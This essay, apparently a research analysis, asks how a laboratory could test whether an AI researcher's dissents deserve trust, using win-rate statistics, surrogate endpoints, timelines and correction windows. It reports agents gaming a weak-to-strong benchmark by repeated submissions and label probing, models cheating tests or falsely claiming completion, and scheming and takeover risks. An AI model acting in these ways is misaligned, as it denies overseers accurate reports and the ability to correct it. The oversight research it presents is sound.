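Specialised training can make models much better at predicting results. *MLE-World* (2026) trained a model to predict what machine-learning programs will print when they run. It was right for 77.9% of new programs, compared with 41.1% for the best general model. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a small model to choose which of two published ideas scored better on a benchmark. It was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for the much larger GPT-5. The main test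 set covered the same years as the training set, so they also built a second test set from results published since 2024 to guard against leakage.

Records of past experiments can help as much as a better model. Wang and colleagues measured how well Claude Opus 5 ranked untried changes, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a useless one. Giving the model logs from the same research setup raised the average correlation from 0.506 to 0.774. In a separate test, logs from other setups raised it from 0.628 to 0.729. When the model had to pick three of 16 candidates, the gain lost by missing the best one fell by 58% with logs from the same setup and 52% with logs from other setups.

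In one setup, the weakest of 13 models ranked changes better with logs than the strongest did without them. An AI researcher's win rate may therefore depend heavily on which logs it can read. A laboratory should record which logs the AI had, and give the lead the same logs before treating a dispute as a test of judgment.

### Why these figures are not win rates

We can infer little about disputes from an accuracy of 82% without knowing how accurate the human is on the same questions. If their errors are independent, an AI researcher that is right 82% of the time will be right in about 60% of its disputes with a lead who is right 75% of the time. That share falls to half with an equally accurate lead and to 34% with one who is right 90% of the time. Neither Bansal and colleagues nor Kanke tested any humans. *TasteVal* did, but its experts and models worked separately and never had to choose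 between the same two options.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) ran the closest thing to a direct contest in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of published research ideas and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. To limit leakage, every test pair included at least one idea published after the model's cutoff, and the tool could not retrieve papers published after that date. The system picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 test pairs, while ordinary frontier models of the time did no better than chance. On unpublished ideas, it was right 63.6% of the time.

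Wen and colleagues also gave 45 pairs to human experts, five for each topic. The system was right on 29 pairs (64.4%) and the experts' majority vote on 22 (48.9%). They don't report how often only one side was right, but the totals imply that the system alone was right on between 7 and 23 pairs, and the experts alone on seven fewer. The system was therefore right in at least 59% of their disagreements, and in about 65% if the errors were independent.

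Luck alone would produce 23 or more wins in 39 about 17% of the time. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair and did no better than guessing, so beating them doesn't show that the system would beat a lead who had worked on the question for months.

A laboratory could get a better figure by asking a lead to predict the direction of Bansal and colleagues' 269 changes. At nine minutes each, this would take about 40 hours and cost about $4,800 in salary. If the lead were right 75% of the time and the errors were independent, the lead and Opus 5.5 would disagree on about 91 changes. Detecting a 60% win rate in such disagreements reliably would take about 450 changes in total, so 269 are too few. The laboratory would also have to compare the lead with the predictions already collected or with a model trained before October 2026, because the results are now public and later models may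 have learned them.

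## When a quick result stands in for a slow one

Paired runs and replays settle disputes that an experiment can answer within weeks. For slower questions, a laboratory has two kinds of early evidence. The first is a proxy outcome, an early result used in place of the one the laboratory cares about. For example, it might judge the filtering dissent by a medium-sized model when it wants to know about the model it will release. A proxy outcome can mislead the laboratory about whether the dissent was right. The second is an AI researcher's success on quick questions, which the laboratory can take as a sign that the researcher would be right about slow ones, though the two may be unrelated.

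### What a noisy proxy costs

Suppose the early result of a dispute agrees with the late result 70% of the time, and its errors don't depend on who dissented. The early result then works like a 70% accurate verdict, so the formula for wrong verdicts applies. A 60% win rate in late results becomes 54% in early ones, and the laboratory needs 1/(2 × 0.7 − 1)², or 6.25, times as many cases, which raises the number from 153 to about 960.

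| Agreement between early and late results | Win rate in early results | Early results needed | Months at 20 dissents a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58% | about 240 | 12 |
| 80% | 56% | 425 | 21 |
| 70% | 54% | about 960 | 48 |
| 60% | 52% | about 3,800 | about 190 |

Using a proxy this noisy can take longer than waiting for late results. If every late result took exactly three years, the laboratory would have 153 of them after about 44 months, but it would need about 48 months to collect 960 early results. With 200 dissents a month, all from new beliefs, it would collect the early results in 5 months and the late ones in 37. Proxies therefore help most when dissents are plentiful and late results are very slow.

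*DataDecide* (2025) measured how often results from small models agree with results from larger ones, on a question much like the filtering dispute. It trained models of several sizes on 25 collections of text that differed in source and filtering. The ranking at 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two collections would be better at 1 billion parameters in about 80% of comparisons. Agreement would probably be lower for disputed cases, since people tend to argue about options that look similar, and lower still for a larger jump in model size.

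The choice of early measure also matters. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that small models' benchmark scores are often noisy or no better than chance, which supports the AI researcher's complaint in the filtering case. *DataDecide* got better predictions by using the probabilities a model gives to possible answers. Small experiments using these measures could predict several benchmarks more than 80% of the time with 0.01% of the compute.

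### When the early result favours one side

More cases can't correct a proxy that systematically favours one side, just as they can't correct a biased judge. Suppose the AI researcher looks like the winner in early results for 90% of the disputes it will eventually win, but also for half of those it will eventually lose. If its true win rate is 50%, early and late results agree 70% of the time, yet it appears to win 70% of its disputes. An AI researcher that eventually lost every dispute would appear to win half of them. An AI system trained mostly on tasks that are scored quickly could easily come to prefer ideas that look good early, which would produce this pattern.

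Medical researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because waiting to see whether patients live longer makes trials slow. They call an early measure that replaces the outcome of interest a surrogate endpoint. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, argued that a correlation between the two is not enough. He required that a test for a difference between treatments on the surrogate also be a valid test for a difference on the true outcome. In practice this mainly means that, among patients with the same surrogate history, the risk of the true outcome must not depend on the treatment:

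risk of the outcome, given the surrogate and the treatment = risk of the outcome, given the surrogate

The surrogate must also carry some information about the outcome. Otherwise, a treatment could change the surrogate without affecting the patient's prospects.

The condition fails when a treatment affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate. A cancer drug might shrink tumours and still kill patients through its side effects. Drugs that suppress ventricular arrhythmia, a dangerous kind of irregular heartbeat, had a similar problem. Regulators approved them in the mistaken belief that patients with fewer irregular beats would be less likely to die.

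Prentice also shows how hard it is to choose a surrogate that meets the condition. One of his examples is a trial of breast cancer screening that counts diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out hardly ever kill, but narrow enough that women with an advanced cancer face the same risk of death whether or not they were screened.

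When an AI researcher dissents, the treatment is the choice between its option and the lead's. Prentice's condition requires that two options with the same early result have the same prospects later, whoever proposed them. If gains from the AI researcher's options tend to fade and gains from the lead's tend to last, the early result is not a valid surrogate for the later one.

A surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might work as a surrogate for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, a small-model test that works for disputes about training data may be useless for disputes about a model's design.

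Sometimes the bias has a fixable cause. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), based on more than 20,000 training runs, found that small models can rank training datasets differently from large ones. Lowering the small models' learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, raised the correlation between the small-model and large-model rankings above 0.92 for all three model designs tested. More small runs at the usual rate would mostly have repeated the same errors.

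### Combining several early results

A single early measure rarely captures everything that matters later, so economists combine several. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) use older data, which include both early and late outcomes, to predict the late outcome from the early ones. They then use this prediction, the surrogate index, in place of the missing late outcome in a new experiment. In the simplest version, they multiply the new treatment's effect on each early outcome by that outcome's weight in the prediction and add up the results.

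The method rests on three assumptions. Unconfoundedness means that, after adjusting for known differences, the treated and untreated groups in the new experiment are alike apart from the treatment. Surrogacy is Prentice's condition, applied to all the early outcomes together. Comparability means that the early outcomes predict the late one in the same way in the old data and the new experiment.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, for which they had nine years of results. The programme had randomly assigned 4,405 people to receive its services and 1,040 to a control group. The researchers set aside Riverside's long-term results and built the index from data on 13,725 people at three other Californian sites. The programme's actual effect over nine years was to raise average employment by 6.4 percentage points.

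| Quarters of early data | Effect so far (points) | Surrogate index's estimate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The programme's effect faded, so assuming that the effect of the first six quarters would last would have nearly doubled the estimate. The index allowed for fading and came close to the right answer seven and a half years early. With only one quarter of data, its estimate was far too low. Surrogacy clearly failed at that point, since the programme still had a large effect on long-run employment among people with the same first-quarter results.

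The success depended on assumptions that nobody could have checked without the late results. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six quarters of data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. The comparability assumption failed its test, because people in Riverside had slightly lower long-run employment than people elsewhere with the same early results. The estimate was still good, perhaps because a gap that is the same for everyone cancels out when the treated group is compared with the control group.

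Athey and colleagues give an example from online advertising of how an index can fail. People who click on informative advertisements are more likely to buy the product, so clicks predict sales in the old data. A clickbait advertisement then attracts many clicks but sells nothing. Adding time spent on the website to the index would reduce the error.

A laboratory could likewise combine an idea's score on a small model, its score on an unrelated dataset and whether the gain survives further training into an index. But if the laboratory built the index from ideas people had proposed for their own reasons, then applied it to an AI researcher that had learned to raise those scores, the researcher's ideas could resemble the clickbait.

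Early results can also mislead when a hidden cause affects both early and late success. A project with excellent staff may do well at both stages, so an index that ignores staffing would overstate how well an early gain indicates lasting value. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) confirms that the standard method fails when such causes are unobserved, and proposes a correction that uses other variables related to them.

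### Checking a proxy takes slow results

A laboratory can estimate how well early results predict late ones only from cases that have both. Suppose 50 dissents have both, and the early and late results agree in 35. The agreement rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. Across that interval, the number of early results needed to detect a 60% win rate could be from about 400 to 10,000.

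Checking the early result for bias takes more late results. If the early result is right in 80% of the disputes the AI researcher eventually wins and 60% of those it eventually loses, a true win rate of 50% will look like 60%. Detecting the difference between 80% and 60% accuracy with the usual error rates takes about 64 wins and 64 losses, or 128 late results in all. With 153, the laboratory could test the AI researcher's win rate directly and would hardly need the early results. A much larger bias, such as the 90% and 50% in the earlier example, would be detectable after about 15 wins and 15 losses.

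A laboratory could go through its past projects and compare the results of small experiments with the results at full scale. Projects from several years ago already have their late results, and they don't need to have involved a dispute. Athey and colleagues propose a shared "library" of such comparisons, which would record the smallest set of early outcomes that matched the long-term results in each field. A proxy that had worked for many similar projects would be much easier to trust than one with no history.

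Laboratories mostly scale up ideas that did well in small tests, so their archives can show how often early successes later failed, but seldom how often early failures would have succeeded. Judging the filtering dissent requires the second figure, because the AI researcher claims that an idea with no visible effect on small models would work on a larger one. *DataDecide* avoided the problem by training large models on all 25 collections, including those that had looked poor. A laboratory could do something similar by choosing a few early failures at random and running them at full size.

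Old projects also become less comparable as models change, and most of them tested people's ideas. An index built from them may be adequate for an AI researcher that proposes similar ideas, but it is a poor guide if the AI's ideas succeed or fail for unfamiliar reasons. The laboratory will have few late results for such ideas until it has followed some of them for years.

### An early success that did not carry over cleanly

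Anthropic's work on supervising a strong model with a weak one, in which Claude agents closed 97% of the gap and two human researchers 23%, shows how far an early result can be from a late one. The experiment stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April 2026, trained a model with 4 billion parameters using labels from a weaker model with 0.5 billion. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

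(score with the weak model's labels − weak model's score) / (score with correct labels − weak model's score)

If the weak model scored 60% and the strong model could reach 80% with correct labels, recovering 97% of the gap would mean a score of 79.4%, and recovering 23% would mean 64.6%.

The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, and their work on a test of which chat responses people prefer cost about $18,000. The comparison isn't quite even, because the humans only tuned four existing methods while the agents could invent their own. Still, if an AI researcher had dissented in favour of its own method over the humans', its method would have won easily on this measure.

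The result weakened as the test moved further from the original task. The agents' best idea closed much less of the gap on coding than on chat. A second idea worked on mathematics but failed on coding because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse on coding tasks.

Wen and colleagues tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4 that had earlier recovered 78% of the gap, though another idea had done better. In this single trial, it improved the score by only half a point, which was within the noise.

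Part of the reason may be how the agents got their scores. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they gradually tuned their methods to the test data. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. Others changed their answer to one question at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On coding, the agents ran the programs to see whether the code worked, so they didn't need either model's judgment.

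The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks. Some ideas that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on the harder test questions meant to check whether a method generalised. A laboratory should therefore judge a dissent on data that the AI researcher could not have tuned to, and preferably on an entirely different task.

Early results can also be too pessimistic. Reinforcement learning methods mostly failed in this project because the models were small, and Wen and colleagues think the methods might work on more capable ones. The AI researcher in the filtering case makes the same argument, and a laboratory that relied on small models would count such dissents as wrong.

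### Does skill on quick questions carry over?

A laboratory might give up on proxies for slow disputes and judge the AI researcher only by its performance on quick ones. Most published tests of AI research judgment, including those by Jaffe and Sherburn and by Bansal and colleagues, measure skill on quick questions. Using these tests to decide whom to trust on slow questions assumes that both require the same skill.

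The largest attempt to examine this in people is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 participants forecast events ranging from near-term developments to human extinction by 2100. Some were experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the experts were more worried than the superforecasters, especially about AI in the long run. Four months of discussion barely changed either group's views.

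The organisers hoped that short-run accuracy would help to show whose long-run views deserved more trust. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between accuracy on those questions and views on long-run risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Forecasters' accuracy on those questions therefore can't settle the argument about long-run risk.

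This does not show that short-run skill fails to carry over. The comparison was between short-run accuracy and opinions about 2100, because nobody will know for a long time which opinions were right. Suppose the accurate forecasters are also better on long-run questions, while the others guess too high as often as too low. The accurate group's estimates would be closer together but have the same average, so the correlation would be zero despite the difference in skill.

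Thirty-eight questions are also too few to measure skill well. If only a quarter of the variation in accuracy scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and long-run views would appear as about 0.15. With 169 people, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of that size in either direction, so the result would be hard to distinguish from zero.

Many of the questions were also related. AI systems reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks. A participant who expected fast AI progress would have done well on all four questions because of that one belief.

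*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts on the prospect of minds in computers, made a similar comparison. It asked participants to predict one another's answers and found that their accuracy was largely unrelated to their own views, except that the more accurate participants expected faster growth. The survey included only two such questions, and accuracy may have depended on knowing who else was taking part.

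Some evidence suggests that skill carries over, at least for a few years. Superforecasters had done well in earlier tournaments, and they did well again on these questions, which took up to three years to resolve. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But experts were just as accurate as superforecasters on questions in their own fields, so a forecasting record was no better a guide than knowledge of the subject. Individuals in both groups also failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend.

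*Wisdom of crowds* (2020) also suggests that expertise counts for less in long-range forecasts. It found that short-range forecasts of a country's economic output were about three times as accurate as long-range ones. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a study in which 38% to 39% of technology forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those further ahead. It also describes 18 long-range predictions, 13 of which came true. There are almost no studies of such long horizons, so nobody can say with much confidence which result is typical.

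How well an AI researcher's record on quick disputes predicts its record on slow ones depends on the correlation between skill on the two kinds. Suppose win rates average 50% on both kinds and vary by the same amount across AI researchers. An AI researcher known to win 70% of its quick disputes should then win 50% of its slow ones if the correlation is zero, about 56% if it is 0.3, and about 66% if it is 0.8.

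Estimating that correlation requires many AI researchers with records on both kinds of dispute. A thousand more dissents from one researcher would hardly help, and copies of the same model would count as little more than one researcher. Even with 20 separately trained researchers whose win rates were known exactly, the measured correlation could easily fall anywhere between −0.44 and 0.44 if the true one were zero. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030 and will show whether the people who forecast well over three years also forecast well over eight.

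## Whether the record can arrive while correction is still possible

A laboratory that gives an AI researcher too much authority can take it back if people notice the mistake and can still undo its effects. The correction window is the period in which both conditions hold. A laboratory with a ten-year window could finish almost any of the records discussed so far before deciding how far to trust the researcher, but it could finish very few if the window were one year.

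### What could close the window

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, warned in a letter to the Prime Minister on 30 November 2026 that people may stop noticing mistakes because decisions come too fast to review. According to Inc. Russia, the average OpenAI researcher now directs agents that do nearly six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. A researcher who spends two hours a day on review could then have given four hours to each eight-hour day of agent work, and now has about 20 minutes. If agents produce more than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and errors those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

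Slower decisions don't help if people can't follow the research. Even a patient reader could not check an argument built on concepts no human has learned.

People also can't reverse some actions once they discover the mistake. If a laboratory publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it can't recall the copies. An AI researcher with authority over training can have a less visible lasting effect, because it shapes the next model, which then helps to build and check the one after. Removing the researcher does not remove its influence on its successors. Anthropic warns that the rare faults in today's models could compound in this way, becoming more frequent and less understood.

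Some decisions can therefore be corrected for longer than others. A laboratory could probably still cancel an AI researcher's computing budget long after it could no longer undo that researcher's influence on later models.

### What the forecasts of 2026 imply

Most forecasts concern milestones in AI research, which bear only indirectly on how long correction will remain possible. Some of the earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expects the fastest progress, had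 previously given this a 50% chance before 2029.

They changed their minds after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause.

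Anthropic expects that if the current trend holds, AI systems could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. AISI thinks progress could speed up substantially in 2027 but says it doesn't know when or by how much. Shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress, as could AI systems' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results.

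The slow view is based on how AI performs in ordinary work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI systems handling far shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the fast forecasts implied. Anthropic also describes a future in which progress stalls, though it considers this unlikely.

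None of these forecasts gives a definite date, partly because a small change in the growth rate moves the date a lot. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI systems can complete has been doubling about every four months, previously every seven, and that Claude Opus 4.6 could manage 12-hour tasks. Going from 12 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about 7.4 doublings, or about 30 months at the faster rate and 52 at the slower one.

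The required task length is also a guess. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he had lowered the task length he thought necessary from three years to one (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The shorter task length alone removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the current rate. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite task length would correspond to automated coding.

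METR's estimate is uncertain too. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

Even if we knew the correct date for one of these milestones, we would not know when correction stops being possible. People could keep control of an extremely capable AI researcher for years, or lose control earlier by carelessly releasing a weaker system. Zvi sensibly concludes that a plan is bad if it either needs more time than 2027 allows or fails when events take longer.

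### Which records fit in which window

The table shows how many settled dissents a laboratory can expect within windows of different lengths, counted from the day the record starts and calculated with the formula for how verdicts accumulate. A dagger (†) marks values of at least 153, the number of settled dissents needed to detect a 60% win rate under ideal conditions. A double dagger (‡) marks values of at least 1,200, the corrected number.

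| Mean lag | Dissents a month | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 20 | 115 | 235 † | 475 † | 715 † |
| One week | 200 | 1,154 † | 2,354 ‡ | 4,754 ‡ | 7,154 ‡ |
| One year | 20 | 26 | 88 | 272 † | 492 † |
| One year | 200 | 256 † | 883 † | 2,725 ‡ | 4,919 ‡ |
| Three years | 20 | 9 | 36 | 130 | 265 † |
| Three years | 200 | 95 | 359 † | 1,297 ‡ | 2,649 ‡ |

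At 20 dissents a month, the AI researcher does not reach 1,200 settled cases within three years, even with quick verdicts. It reaches 153 within a year only if its disputes are settled quickly. If correction is possible only until the end of 2027, a laboratory that starts now will have a usable record on training settings but almost none on questions that take years to settle.

These counts are again optimistic. If only 150 of every 240 dissents are ever settled, the quick record at 20 a month has 147 cases after a year. If the extra dissents at 200 a month come from old beliefs, no cell in the table reaches the 8,800 cases needed.

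By the time a record is long enough, it may describe a model that the laboratory has already replaced.

A laboratory can lengthen the record with little effort by starting it before it plans to use it. The 24-month column applies to someone who already has a year of entries when a 12-month window opens.

### If AI labour speeds up the verdicts

The record is more likely to arrive in time for correction if most important disputes belong in the quick rows, and Carlsmith gives reasons to think many do. He argues that much alignment research is empirical, and in some ways easier to check than physics or biology. Researchers can inspect and change a model, and their experiments run at computer speed rather than at the speed cells grow. Many alignment experiments also need much less computing than research into making models more capable.

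Carlsmith then suggests using automated empirical research to get better at judging research that no experiment can settle. For example, a laboratory could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI system's training data and test whether the system can help physicists from other fields reach those results. It could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether people who miss them at first find them with AI assistance. Because the answers are known in advance, researchers can quickly test methods for judging questions that are slow to resolve.

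He also distinguishes building AI systems that match the best human researchers from a "hand-off", in which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the work safe or sound. A laboratory could let an automated research process run while people evaluate its results and step in when they find a problem. Correction would then remain possible well after the milestones in the forecasts, for as long as people could still spot problems.

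*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers the clearest evidence that part of this already works. For each of the ten kinds of misbehaviour it studied, four AI agents first surveyed the literature. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods and sharing their results on a forum and a leaderboard. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one H200 chip.

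The agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method got zero if there was any benchmark it didn't improve. Before each training run, an agent had to describe its method in a short paper that it could not change after seeing the result, much like the entry for a dissent. An AI monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model.

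For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. On the seven kinds for which human researchers had submitted ideas, the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea. However, the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts, so some of the agents' advantage comes from luck and repetition.

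Another part of the study is closer to a case of dissent about direction. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets did about equally well. This suggests that the agents didn't need human direction on these problems, but it doesn't show that the directions they chose were better. The agents could also drop a human idea after giving it a fair try, which would have made the two sets more alike.

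If disputes can be settled at this speed, running both options in each of a month's 20 dissents would occupy one chip for 20 hours, at half an hour per run. The limit is then the number of different beliefs the AI researcher has, rather than time. In the case of power seeking, 95% of the agents' methods used the same technique, and the agents also relied mostly on one technique against sycophancy.

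AI labour can also shorten slower disputes when the delay comes from a shortage of researchers. If it cut a three-year lag to one year, a laboratory with 200 dissents a month would have 256 settled cases after six months instead of 95. But it can't shorten the time a failure takes to appear in use. Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may appear only when agents work for days, and may take many long runs to observe reliably. They worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

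The hopeful case is convincing for disputes about training methods with measurable goals. But the table already lists these among the disputes with quick feedback, so the case gives less reason to think a laboratory will learn in time about the others.

### Errors that nobody finds in time

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that the most important verdicts could be wrong without anyone noticing, even if no AI system is trying to deceive people. They work at AISI, so its letter does not independently support their argument.

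They consider a series of AI systems, each of which helps research the safety of the next. At every step, the laboratory needs an overall safety assessment, meaning an estimate of the probability that the new system isn't scheming. Producing one involves what they call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. These include deciding how much a test on a weaker model reveals about a stronger one, and combining many results that depend on the same assumptions.

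The second task can go badly wrong even if every individual result is sound. Suppose a laboratory starts with a 50% chance that a new system is scheming, and ten papers each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But suppose they all assume the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is still a 10% chance that this theory is false and the papers tell the laboratory nothing. The chance of scheming is then

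0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% = about 5%

That is about 50 times higher, and rereading the papers one by one would not reveal the difference.

Human research contains such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to find. Training an AI system on human approval discourages the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For instance, an agent building a test for scheming might choose a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. And because agents produce so much research, reviewers have less time for each piece.

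AI models already misrepresent their work when a task is too hard. Bowkis and colleagues cite company reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily. It is plausible that the errors will become much harder to catch, but nobody has yet demonstrated this.

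Other sciences recover from mistakes by building on them and seeing what fails. Physicists gave up the aether, the medium in which light waves supposedly travelled, after experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. A laboratory may not get a second attempt if a mistaken safety assessment leads it to release a dangerous system. Carlsmith also accepts that a laboratory can repeat a failed training run but may be unable to recover from a flawed safety case.

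Errors of this kind make the table misleading because a dissent with an undetected error quickly gets a wrong verdict instead of staying open. Suppose an AI researcher is right in half of its hard-to-judge disputes, and reviewers miss its mistake in 30% of the cases where it is wrong. It will appear to win 65% of these disputes (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3). At 200 dissents a month, the laboratory would have 1,154 verdicts after six months. If the cases were independent, it would report the 65% figure with a margin of error of only 3 points.

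If the mistakes were discovered after three years of use on average, the last two rows would apply, with 9 or 95 correctly settled cases after six months. No row would apply if the mistakes were discovered only when a misaligned system acted on its own goals.

Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that people can check many experiments. They disagree about how much of the remaining judgment AI systems will have to supply, and whether people can check it. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case requires some conceptual judgment to join the evidence, but he is cautiously optimistic that a laboratory can automate alignment research without major conceptual advances. Bowkis and colleagues reply that even routine experiments contain many judgment calls, such as which behaviours to look for and how to read a transcript. The weak-to-strong project gives their view some support, because its researchers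 failed to predict any of their agents' tricks, although they did discover the tricks before anyone relied on the results.

Experiments could narrow the disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team use an AI system to hide errors in a body of research while another team tries to find them. If reviewers found 70% of the planted errors, a laboratory could use that rate to correct the apparent 65% win rate to 50%. The correction would be too small if AI systems' natural errors were harder to find than the planted ones.

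### Lengthening the window

Slowing AI development would allow more time to find out whether a researcher's dissent was right. Carlsmith considers a slowdown important even if automated alignment research works, because doing that research frantically during very rapid progress would be dangerous. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 assumes no such slowdown.

Extending the window increases the number of settled disputes proportionally more when disputes settle slowly. Doubling the window from 12 months to 24 roughly doubles the number of quick disputes settled. With a three-year lag and 20 dissents a month, the number settled grows from 36 to 130, or 3.6 times as many, because old dissents are still being settled as new ones arrive.

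The number of settled cases also depends on what the laboratory slows down. Suppose an AI researcher raises 20 dissents a month for a year, and the laboratory then stops all AI research. With a one-year lag, the laboratory has 88 settled cases when it stops and about 184 a year later, because most of the open cases get a verdict during that year. The second figure assumes that the open disputes can be settled without the AI researcher's own work. If the laboratory instead lets the same AI researcher continue and only delays building more capable models, it has 272 settled cases at the end of the second year.

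The main objection to a slowdown is that it may let less cautious developers catch up. Anthropic raises this objection but supports having the option to pause, and expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. A pause by one company would mostly change who was in front, and a joint pause would be hard to police because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Anthropic points out that the trust and means of inspection needed for earlier arms control agreements took decades to build. Carlsmith also doubts that a long global pause is achievable, which is one reason he wants to automate alignment research.

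If Naam is right about how AI performs in real work, there is already more time for correction than forecasts of fast progress imply, and less need to slow down. A laboratory can't rely on a deliberate slowdown or on progress being slow, so it needs a way to decide before its record is complete.

### Deciding with an unfinished record

A laboratory doesn't have to establish that an AI researcher has good judgment before following one of its dissents. It needs to compare the expected costs of two mistakes. Let p be the chance that the AI researcher is right in this dispute, F the cost of wrongly following it, and O the cost of wrongly overruling it. Following costs less on average if (1 − p)F is smaller than pO, which means

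p > F/(F + O)

After 12 wins in 18 disputes, the sceptical laboratory described earlier gave the AI researcher a 55% chance of winning the next one. Suppose the researcher now objects to a training setting, and wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting the objection would waste 300 hours of computing. The laboratory should accept the objection if its chance of being right is above 300/600, or 50%. At 55%, accepting it saves an expected 0.55 × 300 − 0.45 × 300 = 30 hours compared with rejecting it. The laboratory can therefore decide after 18 cases, without waiting for 153.

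The threshold for following the AI researcher is lower if the laboratory can reverse its decision. If 100 hours of training are enough to show that the researcher's setting is failing, wrongly choosing it wastes only those 100 hours.

| Decision | Cost of wrongly following | Cost of wrongly overruling | Chance of being right needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the AI researcher's training setting to the end | 300 hours | 300 hours | 50% |
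| Use it, with a check after 100 hours | 100 hours | 300 hours | 25% |
| Publish a model's weights without two more months of tests | 100 units | 1 unit | 99% |
| Delay a release to which the AI researcher objects | 1 unit | 100 units | 1% |

In the third row, the lead wants two more months of tests before the laboratory publishes a model's weights, and the AI researcher thinks the tests so far are enough. Under the invented figures, releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, so the laboratory should overrule the AI researcher. A longer record is unlikely to change that. If the researcher's true win rate is 60%, more verdicts will only bring the estimate closer to 60%. The researcher would have to win about 300 similar disputes in a row before the laboratory could be reasonably confident of a 99% win rate, and the laboratory might publish weights only a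 few times a year.

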